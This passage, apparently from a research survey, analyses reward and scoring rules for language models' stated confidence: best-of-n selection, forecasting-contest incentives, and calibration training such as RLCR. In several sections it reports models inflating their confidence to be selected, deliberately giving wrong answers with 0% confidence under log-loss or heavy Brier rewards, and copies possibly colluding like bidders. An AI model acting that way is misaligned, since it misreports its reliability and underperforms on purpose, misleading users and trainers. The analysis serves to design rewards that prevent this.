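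A designer who knows the size of the bonus can try to cancel it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules that keep forecasts truthful when the expert has a stake in the decision. Cancelling the bonus is harder in training if the advantage of winning isn't an explicit number in the reward.

### Paying for the improvement over the runner-up

Private credit can be fixed by subtracting from the winner's score the points that the runner-up, the attempt with the second-highest report, would have earned. The winner gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 point if the runner-up is right, and the other attempts get nothing.

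A weak attempt that reports 100% against honest rivals now earns 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 on average. If it reports 30%, it wins only when the runner-up is also weak, so it earns zero on average. Overstating therefore lowers its average score by 0.35, the same as under shared credit. The loss is the same because this rule gives an attempt the shared credit minus what the group would have earned without it, and its report can't affect the subtracted part. An attempt that adds nothing also earns nothing, whereas under shared credit it would get points for its rivals' work.

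This payment requires a grade for the runner-up's answer as well as the winner's. A second-price rule avoids that by charging the winner the runner-up's report, as in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The winner's expected payoff is p minus the runner-up's report, so winning is worthwhile only when p is higher. An attempt's own report affects whether it wins but not what it is charged, so reporting p is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the rivals report. Unlike shared credit, this rule gives an attempt some reason to report an accurate number, although errors that don't change the winner still carry no penalty.

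The table gives a weak attempt's average payoff when its rivals report their confidence honestly, and the accuracy when every attempt reports the confidence that maximizes its own payoff.

| Payment | Reports 30% | Reports 100% | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 0.65 | 0.30 | 71% |
| Private credit | 0.03 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Private credit, penalty of 1 | −0.04 | −0.40 | 62%, with no answer 32% of the time |
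| Brier score, bonus of 0.2 | −0.19 | −0.50 | 71%, with inflated reports |
| Winner minus runner-up | 0 | −0.35 | 71% |
| Second price | 0 | −0.35 | 71% |

The argument for the second-price rule assumes that a rival's report gives no information about an attempt's own chance of being right. This assumption fails for attempts at the same question because they share its difficulty. In the earlier example with "high" and "low" reports, a "high" attempt is right 86% of the time. But if there are two attempts and both are "high", the question is probably easy, and each is right 92% of the time. An attempt that reports 87% against a rival's honest 86% then always wins and pays 0.86 for an answer worth 0.92, so honest reporting is no longer the best response.

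Grading the runner-up's actual answer avoids this problem because a hard question makes both the winner and the runner-up less likely to be right. Shared credit has the same advantage. Both methods reward an attempt for ranking itself correctly against the other attempts at the same question, which is what selection requires.

Some systems already have AI agents compete for tasks based on their confidence. *Agora* (2026) calculates each agent's bid by raising its calibrated confidence to a power between 0 and 1 and subtracting a weighted cost. If two agents cost the same, the one with higher calibrated confidence still bids higher, so the formula doesn't by itself discourage overstatement.

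*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent with a good estimate can still submit a distorted one when the number determines who gets a scarce resource. Its payment rule cancels the benefit of being chosen, adds the value of verified outcomes, and charges the agent for the opportunities its selection takes from others. The charge plays the same role as subtracting the runner-up's result. The proof assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, which may not hold for a model trained over many rounds.

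Computer scientists studied a version of this problem before language models. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2012) considers how to assign tasks to agents who privately know their costs and their chances of failing.

Rewarding honest reports can't give an attempt information it lacks. *MarketBench* (2026) models contracts that pay an AI agent only if it completes its task, and concludes that bidding adds little if the agent's self-assessment is a noisy version of what the buyer already knows. The same limit applies to attempts at one question. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the best confidence measure they tested ranked the right response above the wrong one in only 62% of pairs, and rewarding honesty wouldn't necessarily raise that figure.

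### What forecasting contests show

Human forecasters face a similar conflict between accuracy and winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who earn a proper score but also care about beating each other. A competitive forecaster typically reports probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones she believes, so even a well-calibrated forecaster can look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the exaggeration can correct for it. Lichtendahl and Winkler also proposed joint scoring rules, based on sharing business, that make honest reports optimal again by encouraging cooperation.

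The correction works as long as different beliefs lead to different reports. If every attempt reports 100%, the selector can't use the reports to tell their beliefs apart.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simple example in which honest reporting lowers a forecaster's chance of winning. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes it has a 90% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead reports slightly more than 90%, she wins whenever it does happen, which she considers 80% likely.

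Contestants do behave this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the submission most likely to win a prize. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a similar incentive in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus that pay only the top few places.

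Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. For a given set of rival reports and outcomes, such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, so some different reports must lead to the same result.

Their solution is a lottery, which they call ELF. It uses a proper score R between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty, and gives forecaster i the prize with probability

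1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average R of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the method of subtracting the others' average. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she does best by maximising her own expected score, which means reporting honestly.

In exchange for this honesty, the lottery chooses the best forecaster only slightly more often than chance. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.9% if she reports 91%. With n contestants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is one half when there are four. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest with one event and two forecasters is better at selecting the more accurate one. A second version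 holds a lottery for each of many independent events and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It picks the best forecaster almost every time.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) disproves some forecasters' claim that honesty is the best strategy in any contest with enough questions. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows whether each event is 10% or 90% likely, while the others know nothing and report 50%. The informed forecaster improves her chance of winning by reporting 30% and 70%, halfway towards the others. This lowers her average score but makes it less variable, which protects her lead. The incentive doesn't disappear as the number of events grows.

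Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will report approximately honestly if each has a reasonable chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. The possible distortion shrinks as the uncertainty in their score difference grows. With more than two forecasters, Monroe and colleagues expect even the good ones to have an incentive to exaggerate again, because each must beat the best of the others.

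Best-of-n selection differs from these contests in two ways. Contestants all forecast the same event, whereas each attempt forecasts whether its own answer is right. More importantly, a contest ranks the reports after the outcome is known, while the selector ranks them before. A contestant who exaggerates loses if the event goes the other way, and that risk sometimes makes honesty or even hedging worthwhile. Under private credit, an attempt that reports 100% takes no such risk. The selector picks it before its answer is checked, and a wrong answer gets no credit, the same as not being selected. The contest results therefore probably understate the incentive to inflate.

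The lottery can still be useful in training. A program could keep the attempt with the highest reported confidence and separately award credit by ELF after grading all the answers. Being selected would then earn no credit, so selection would give no reason to inflate the reported confidence.

### Paying experts in shares

An honest report can come with a bad answer. Under a Brier score alone, an attempt that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence has a penalty of zero, while an honest strong attempt has an expected penalty of 0.09 and an honest weak one 0.21.

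*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) analyses this problem for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. If the expert earns a Brier score for the prediction, he prefers actions with predictable results. He would rather recommend an action that is certain to fail than a better one whose outcome is uncertain.

They ask which payments make the expert reveal the best action and honestly predict its outcome. They find that all such payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Owning shares makes him want the project to succeed, and the number he buys shows how well he expects it to do. Apart from his beliefs about the decision maker's own evidence, the payment can strictly encourage honesty only about which action is best and how much value he expects from it. This limit doesn't matter for a question with right and wrong answers, because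 the expected value of an answer is its chance of being right.

For one attempt, let each share pay 1 point if the answer is right, and let the price rise steadily from 0 for the first fraction of a share to 1 for the last. Buying q shares costs q²/2, so the payoff is

qc − q²/2.

An attempt maximizes its expected payoff by buying q = p, which gives p²/2. A strong attempt then earns 0.405 and a weak one 0.045. A weak attempt that reports 90% loses 0.135 on average, and one that gives a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero. The payoff equals half of c − (q − c)², which is credit for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. This reward therefore encourages an attempt both to find a good answer and to report its chance of being right honestly, as long as being selected brings no extra credit.

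Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, in general none of them may profit if the project fails. One drawback they note is that experts whose private information turns out to be useless may still earn something, because the payment can't depend simply on how much a report changes the decision.

The simplest arrangement gives every expert a fixed share of the result, which is the same as shared credit. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020) shows that such contracts give the experts the same preferences over projects as the company, but reward accurate forecasts only insofar as they help choose a good project. Experts may also do too little research, because each does all of his own research but receives only part of the benefit. In the four-attempt example, if one attempt makes no effort and is always weak, the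 group's accuracy falls only from 71% to 65%. If training also penalises long responses, shared credit could therefore encourage attempts to leave the work to others.

Another difficulty is that a decision maker normally observes only the outcome of the option she chooses. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that an expert strictly prefers to make honest predictions about every option only if the decision maker chooses each option with positive probability. For best-of-n, this would mean sometimes keeping an attempt with low reported confidence. The problem disappears in training if an answer key is available, because a program can grade every attempt, including those the selector would have rejected.

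Using several forecasters can remove the need to choose at random. If the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee an honest forecast for that option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) starts from an earlier proof of this limit and avoids it by using two or more forecasters whose scores add up to zero, so that one can raise its score by correcting another's exaggeration. But the forecasters must be able to assess the same options. Parallel attempts have no access to each other's answers, so the method would need extra runs that evaluate all the answers.

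### Are copies of one model rivals?

Treating attempts as rivals is questionable because they are copies of one model, so training can't change one without changing the others.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of identical players who all receive the same payoff. One example is two self-driving taxis running the same software. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. If both taxis follow the same fixed plan, they go to the same place and leave one group behind. The best they can do without coordinating is to each flip a coin, which serves both groups half the time.

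Their main theorem is that if no small change made by all the copies together can improve a shared strategy, then no single copy can raise the common payoff by changing its own behavior, even by a large amount. Suppose one copy could raise the payoff by switching to another action. If every copy switched with a tiny probability, it would be far more likely that exactly one switched than that several did. The group would then gain on average, which contradicts the assumption that no small shared change can improve the strategy.

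This theorem applies to the four-attempt example when credit is shared. If every attempt reports 100%, one copy can raise accuracy from 45% to about 48% by reporting less when its attempt is weak. The theorem then implies that universal overclaiming isn't even a local optimum, so a small change by all the copies would improve accuracy. Training can find that improvement only if the model sometimes reports less than 100%, because otherwise it has no examples of lower reports to learn from.

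Emmons and colleagues also show that shared strategies involving chance are often unstable. If one taxi starts to favour one destination, the second taxi does better by always going to the other. Honest ranking doesn't have this weakness because it picks a strong attempt whenever there is one, so no combination of reporting strategies can make the group more accurate.

The theorem doesn't cover private credit because the copies receive different payoffs. Only the attempt whose answer is kept can receive credit, so the four private credits add up to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the same total as a single unit of shared credit. Each attempt gains by inflating its confidence alone, but the model as a whole loses when all of them do, since an average attempt earns 0.11 when all report 100% and 0.18 when all report honestly.

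The effect of training depends on how it uses those rewards. If it makes each attempt's text more or less likely according to that attempt's own reward, it strengthens whatever helped one attempt beat the others. Copies of the same model then learn as if they were rivals. If training instead uses the total reward of all four attempts for each of them, the attempts share credit for that total.

With ELF, by contrast, the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the attempts report, so training on the total would give the model nothing to learn from. The lottery encourages honesty only if each attempt's text gets credit for its own result. Under a second-price rule, a model trained to maximise the copies' total payoff could learn to act like colluding bidders in an auction, reporting very low numbers in the right order. The selection would stay accurate, but the price would fall to almost nothing.

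Treating the attempts as one decision maker with imperfect recall doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose a weak attempt under private credit assumes that every other weak attempt will make the same choice. If they all report 90%, every report is the same and each weak attempt earns 0.075 on average, compared with 0.03 if they are all honest. Strong attempts lose much more than weak ones gain, falling from 0.62 to 0.23, so honesty is the better policy to choose before anyone knows which attempts will be strong. But an attempt that knows it is weak still prefers to inflate its report, just as the absent-minded driver may doubt his plan once he reaches an exit.

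Under shared credit, honesty is best for an attempt both before and after it learns that it is weak. A weak attempt receives 0.65 if all the weak attempts are honest and 0.41 if they all report 90%.

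## Training models to state their chance of being right

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model stated 95% confidence or 5%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA questions, and it then got 63.0% of them right. When they asked for its confidence, it nearly always gave a number between 90% and 100%. The calibration error was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, as it would be if every report were 100%. The same was true on six other sets of questions, where 53.9% of answers were right and the error was 0.46.

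That model never had to state its confidence during training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, had models state a numerical confidence throughout training but used a reward that did not depend on it. Of the eight rewards they compared for bias in confidence, this one generally produced the most overconfidence.

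### Adding a Brier penalty

The method that Damani and colleagues propose, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier. The expected reward is therefore

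p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The reported chance q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p, so honesty is optimal. With an honest report, the expected reward is p², which increases with the chance of being right. This reward is twice the payment in shares from the previous section.

However, the reward increases more for improvements to answers that are already likely to be right. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 on average, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in either case. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.09 on average, not much more than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

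### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

That margin disappears if the penalty is too heavy. With the Brier penalty doubled, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Tan and colleagues prove that a Brier penalty is safe only if its weight is at most 1.

Log loss, another proper scoring rule, fails even at a weight of 1. It adds ln q to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. An honest attempt then expects

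p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Below 27%, a small increase in that chance lowers the expected reward.

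This happens because log loss has no upper limit. At 1% confidence, a wrong answer scores about −0.01, but a right one scores 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6. Under RLCR, a right answer with 0% confidence scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, and at any higher confidence the right answer scores more. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule is safe if the extra penalty for being right never exceeds the reward for a right answer. For log loss, no finite reward is large enough unless the lowest confidence the model can report is above 0%.

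Damani and colleagues compared log loss with the Brier penalty on a guessing task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and state 0% confidence. After training with log loss, it answered −1 almost every time and had 0% accuracy and a perfect calibration score. After training with the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

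The same log-loss reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But Tan and colleagues did find deliberate failure on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two source paragraphs at random, so that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. Its accuracy was:

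| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Some responses gave "Unknown" as the answer, with 0% confidence. On the maths dataset DeepMath-103K, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the easy problems, which the correctness-only model solved 53% of the time. The doubled Brier penalty makes giving up worthwhile only on problems with less than a 50% chance of success, so the model apparently also learned to give up on problems where an honest attempt would have earned a higher reward. On BigMath, another maths dataset, accuracy fell only slightly.

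A reward that passes the theoretical test can still lower accuracy. One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards gives q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an attempt has a 30% chance of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, the expected reward is only 0.05. On DeepMath, this reward cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%, while RLCR cut it to 51%. A likely reason is that attempting hard problems earned too little reward, although neither reward did much harm on the other datasets.

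Leaving out the reward for correctness is worse. Both research groups found that models then learned to give wrong answers and report a 0% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues started with a model that already answered well, and training it with the Brier penalty alone reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Calibration gains and their limits

RLCR improved calibration greatly on questions like those in training and less on others. The first two columns of results are for HotpotQA and the last two are averages over six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, maths and science:

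| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

An error of 0.21 means that stated confidence on unfamiliar tasks was still about 21 percentage points away from actual accuracy, mostly because it was too high. Luck also affected the averages. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it always reported 85–100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

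When right and wrong answers to different HotpotQA questions were paired, RLCR increased how often the right answer had higher confidence, from 50% to 69% of pairs. The gains were smaller with two other models. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, but each gave the right answer higher confidence in only 58% of pairs.

On maths, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7%, compared with 72.9%). But the model's written analyses of its doubts were generic and often had little to do with the particular solution. Damani and colleagues therefore made a variant that first learned from 500 better analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the share of correctly ordered pairs on maths from 67% to 78%.

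Outside maths, the variant was less accurate than ordinary RLCR, at 43.8% compared with 50.9%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned from maths problems.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in contradictory answers sums to at most 1, as it ideally should because only one of them can be right. They ran the RLCR model repeatedly on the same question, averaged its confidence in each distinct answer and added the averages. The sum was close to 1 on HotpotQA. It was above 1 on unfamiliar questions, but closer to 1 than the sum for the model trained only on correctness.

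Confidence reports for contradictory answers can all be honest even when they add up to more than 1, because no attempt has access to the others. In the four-attempt example, two strong attempts disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens 18% of the time. Their honest reports then add up to 1.8. But sums that are regularly above 1 are evidence of overconfidence, and they make selection harder because the selector has to choose between contradictory answers that all have high confidence.

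### Separate credit for the answer and the report

RLCR combines two goals in one number. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting score, called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/σ,

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes every token in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many versions, including the one that Damani and colleagues used for RLCR, leave out the division by σ.

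When a whole response gets a single reward, training can reinforce or discourage the wrong part of it. Suppose four attempts are all correct, three with a stated confidence of 90% and one with 20%. Under RLCR, the first three each receive a reward of 0.99 and the last receives 0.36. The mean is 0.83, so the last attempt has an advantage of −0.47, and training makes its correct solution less likely along with its poor confidence estimate.

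Pavlenko and colleagues calculate two advantages instead. Solution tokens get credit only for correctness, and the tokens of the analysis and confidence report get credit only for the Brier score. In the example, all four solutions get the same credit, and only the 20% report counts against the last attempt.

The second advantage needs a fair comparison, because each report follows a different solution. Suppose six attempts are right and report 90%, for a penalty of 0.01 each. Two others are wrong and report 30% and 50%, for penalties of 0.09 and 0.25. The average penalty across all eight is 0.05. Both wrong attempts have higher penalties than that, so training against this average would discourage even the 30% report, which is the better of the two. Pavlenko and colleagues instead compare wrong attempts only with wrong attempts, and right ones only with right ones. The average penalty among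 the wrong attempts is 0.17, so training favors the 30% report and discourages the 50% one.

The model still does best by reporting its true confidence, because its answer is already right or wrong before it writes the report, and the report can't change whether its penalty is compared with the average for right or wrong attempts. But the comparison needs several right and several wrong attempts in each group. If only one attempt is wrong, its penalty equals the average for wrong attempts, so the model gets no credit or blame for that report.

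Pavlenko and colleagues compared this method with RLCR on three Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, separate credit | Calibration error, RLCR | Calibration error, separate credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct | MATH-500 | 68.7% | 67.9% | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| 7B Base | MATH-500 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 7B Base | GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.7% | 0.037 | 0.039 |
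| 7B Base | AIME | 9.4% | 9.5% | 0.092 | 0.126 |
| 7B Instruct | MATH-500 | 78.6% | 77.3% | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 89.8% | 89.1% | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 7B Instruct | AIME | 11.9% | 12.9% | 0.132 | 0.096 |

Neither method is clearly better, though comparing each report with the whole group's average was riskier. With the 7B Instruct model on GSM8K, this comparison gave a calibration error of 0.125 and an accuracy of only 82.4%.

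The clearest advantage of separate credit is that it makes log loss usable. When Pavlenko and colleagues added log loss to a single combined reward, the model often learned to refuse to answer and to report almost no confidence. When only the confidence report's tokens got credit for log loss, the model had no incentive to fail on purpose, because its solutions earned credit only for being right. The model learned more slowly than with the Brier score but reached 76.7% on MATH-500 after twice as much training.

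Damani and colleagues had tried a similar method, with less success. They took a model already trained for correctness and trained only its analysis and confidence report. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones in just 53% of pairs. Pavlenko and colleagues trained both parts together from the start, which may explain their better results.

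### Adding reference accuracy

C3RL, the training method behind the stopping rule described earlier, uses what the model could do before training. Yang and colleagues ran the untrained model ten times on each of about 106,000 questions. They recorded whether it got all ten answers right (13,700 questions), some of them (68,100) or none (24,300). The reward then has three parts:

- Correctness: 1 point for a right answer.
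- Calibration: the model rates its confidence from 1 to 10. It gains β points if it is right with a rating above 5 or wrong with a rating of 5 or less, and loses β points otherwise.
- Reference accuracy: it gains α points for a right answer to a question it had always got wrong, and loses α points for a wrong answer to one it had always got right.

The calibration part of the reward depends only on whether the rating is above or below 5. If the model's chance of being right is p, a rating above 5 adds β(2p − 1) to the reward on average, which is positive when p is more than one half. A 6 and a 10 add the same amount, so this reward, unlike the Brier score, gives a model no reason to report less confidence when its chance of being right is 60% than when it is 95%.

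It also discourages deliberate failure only if β is small enough. An attempt with a low rating has an expected reward of β + p(1 − 2β), while a deliberately wrong one gets β. Without the reference part, trying is worthwhile if β is below one half. The reference part makes trying more attractive.

Averaged over three sets of text questions, the results were:

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
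|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RLCR | 64.4% | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | C3RL without reference accuracy | 64.7% | 0.142 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RLCR | 46.7% | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | C3RL without reference accuracy | 49.3% | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | C3RL | 50.1% | 0.159 |

Reference accuracy improved calibration with the Qwen model but made it slightly worse with Llama, so the results only partly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it improves calibration. With Llama, RLCR was better calibrated, though less accurate. The reference part of the reward doesn't depend on the confidence rating, so any effect it has on calibration must be indirect.

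### The same reward, different selected accuracy

RLCR and C3RL score each attempt on its own, without considering which attempt a selector would keep. In the four-attempt example, honest attempts earn an average RLCR reward of

1/4 × 0.9² + 3/4 × 0.3² = 0.27,

and the selector is right 71% of the time. Now suppose instead that a quarter of the questions are easy, so that every attempt at them has a 90% chance of being right, and that every attempt at the others has a 30% chance. Honest attempts earn 0.27 again. But all four attempts at a question now report the same number, so the selector picks at random and is right only 45% of the time.

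RLCR rewards a model for separating strong attempts from weak ones. If every attempt in the first case reported 45%, the average reward would drop to about 0.20. But RLCR gives just as much reward for separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help the selector choose among attempts at the same question. A model that can judge a question more easily than its own solution can get most of the available reward that way.

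Some training targets don't reward a model for giving its correct attempts higher confidence than its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between comparing an attempt's confidence with that attempt's own result and comparing it with the average accuracy of all attempts at the question. The second target suits a forecast made before answering. For confidence reported after answering, it would reward the model for giving the same number on every attempt at a question.

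Damani and colleagues found that the confidence reported by models trained with RLCR varied noticeably more between separate attempts at a question than between repeated ratings of one answer. The reported confidence therefore reflects something about the particular attempt, but this variation alone doesn't show that right attempts get higher numbers.

The way a model states confidence before reinforcement learning also limits what a reward can teach it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models' stated confidence is concentrated on a few values at the start and stays that way through reinforcement learning. Training can't reward a report of 40% if the model never gives one. The paper therefore adds a round of supervised training first, in which the model learns confidence reports for both right and wrong responses but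 learns solutions only from the right ones. With all five reinforcement learning methods tested, this improved calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewards that compare attempts

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, compare the model's stated confidence in each answer with its stated confidence in other answers. They pool 384 attempts at 12 questions, sort them by confidence and find the lowest cutoff above which the error rate stays within a chosen limit. Right answers earn points above the cutoff and lose points below it, wrong answers do the opposite, and the points increase with distance from the cutoff. They repeat this for several error limits and add rewards for stating varied confidence levels.

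On three sets of maths problems, a user who tolerated a 5% error rate could accept 42.4% of the answers from a model trained this way, compared with 0.8% from one trained with RLCR. Both models were right 73.1% of the time. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, so a cutoff had to accept or reject large groups of answers together.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's cutoff reward favors extreme confidence reports. For a fixed cutoff, a model does best by reporting 100% for an attempt with a 60% chance of being right, and 0% for one with a 40% chance. They blame older rewards for pushing confidence towards 0 and 1, but the Brier score, on average, favors reporting the true probability. Their rewards for variety counteract the cutoff reward's push towards extremes, which may be why they matter so much. Without the reward for spreading reports across the scale,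 the share of acceptable answers fell from 42.4% to 20.1%.

When Rodriguez and Rohrbach calculated cutoffs from only the 32 attempts at a single question, that share was zero. They conclude that such small pools give unstable cutoffs. But their test compares answers to different questions, so it doesn't show whether the smaller pools would have helped a selector.

The closest of these methods to training within-question ranking comes from Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with models that answer questions about images, sampling eight attempts per question. For every pair of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the penalty is

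max(0, 0.05 − (q_right − q_wrong)).

If the model reports 60% confidence in the right attempt and 80% in the wrong one, the penalty is 0.25. The penalty is zero once its confidence in the right attempt is at least 5 points higher. Because the penalty depends only on the difference between the two numbers, it doesn't by itself encourage accurate ones. Cui and colleagues combine it with a second penalty for being as confident about a blurred or damaged image as about the clean one.

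They report that the ranking penalty mainly improved accuracy, while the image penalty mainly improved calibration. Their main metrics are accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score, none of which measures how often the most confident attempt is right.

### Training on the kept answer

A more direct approach is to reward the result of the whole procedure. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, treat k attempts as a unit and maximize the expected value of

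f(y₁, …, yₖ),

where f can be any score for the set of attempts. They apply this to coverage, where f is 1 if any attempt is right, and to majority voting, where f is 1 if the winning answer is right. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) starts from the same general formula and then concentrates on coverage. To train for selection by confidence, f would be 1 if the attempt with the highest stated confidence is right.

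Shared credit, the obvious way to do this, gives every attempt the value of f as its reward. Standard GRPO can't train the model on this reward because it subtracts the group mean, which equals every attempt's reward. If the kept answer is right, all four attempts earn 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If it is wrong, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The model therefore doesn't learn to rank honestly, even though the previous section showed that honest ranking is the best policy under shared credit.

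One solution is to divide the attempts at a question into groups, for example 32 attempts into eight groups of four, and compare each group's result with the average of all the groups. Attempts in a successful group would then get positive credit, even if they contributed nothing, which makes the learning signal noisy. Tang and colleagues note that the noise grows with the number of attempts that share a result.

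Their own solution is to credit each attempt with the difference it made:

Aᵢ = f(all attempts) − f(all attempts except i).

They prove that training with this credit still maximizes the original goal on average, because the subtracted part doesn't depend on attempt i. When attempts are selected by confidence, removing one that the selector didn't keep changes nothing, so that attempt gets zero credit. Removing the kept attempt puts the runner-up in its place, so the kept attempt gets 1 if it is right and the runner-up is wrong, −1 if it is wrong and the runner-up is right, and zero otherwise. This is the same as the previous section's reward for improving on the runner-up, under which a weak attempt loses by overstating its confidence.

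Subtracting the group mean from these credits is much less harmful. Tang and colleagues show that training then maximizes the average result the group would get with one attempt left out. With selection by confidence, a program meant to train for the best of four attempts would in effect train for the best of three.

The main drawback is that few attempts get a nonzero score. With honest reports in the four-attempt example, the kept answer and the runner-up differ in correctness in about 46% of groups, so only about one attempt in nine gets one. RLCR gives nearly every attempt some feedback. Tang and colleagues' credit for coverage is also sparse, because an attempt gets it only if it is the only correct one in its group. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and groups of four, training for coverage beat ordinary training slightly on maths problems and significantly on code.

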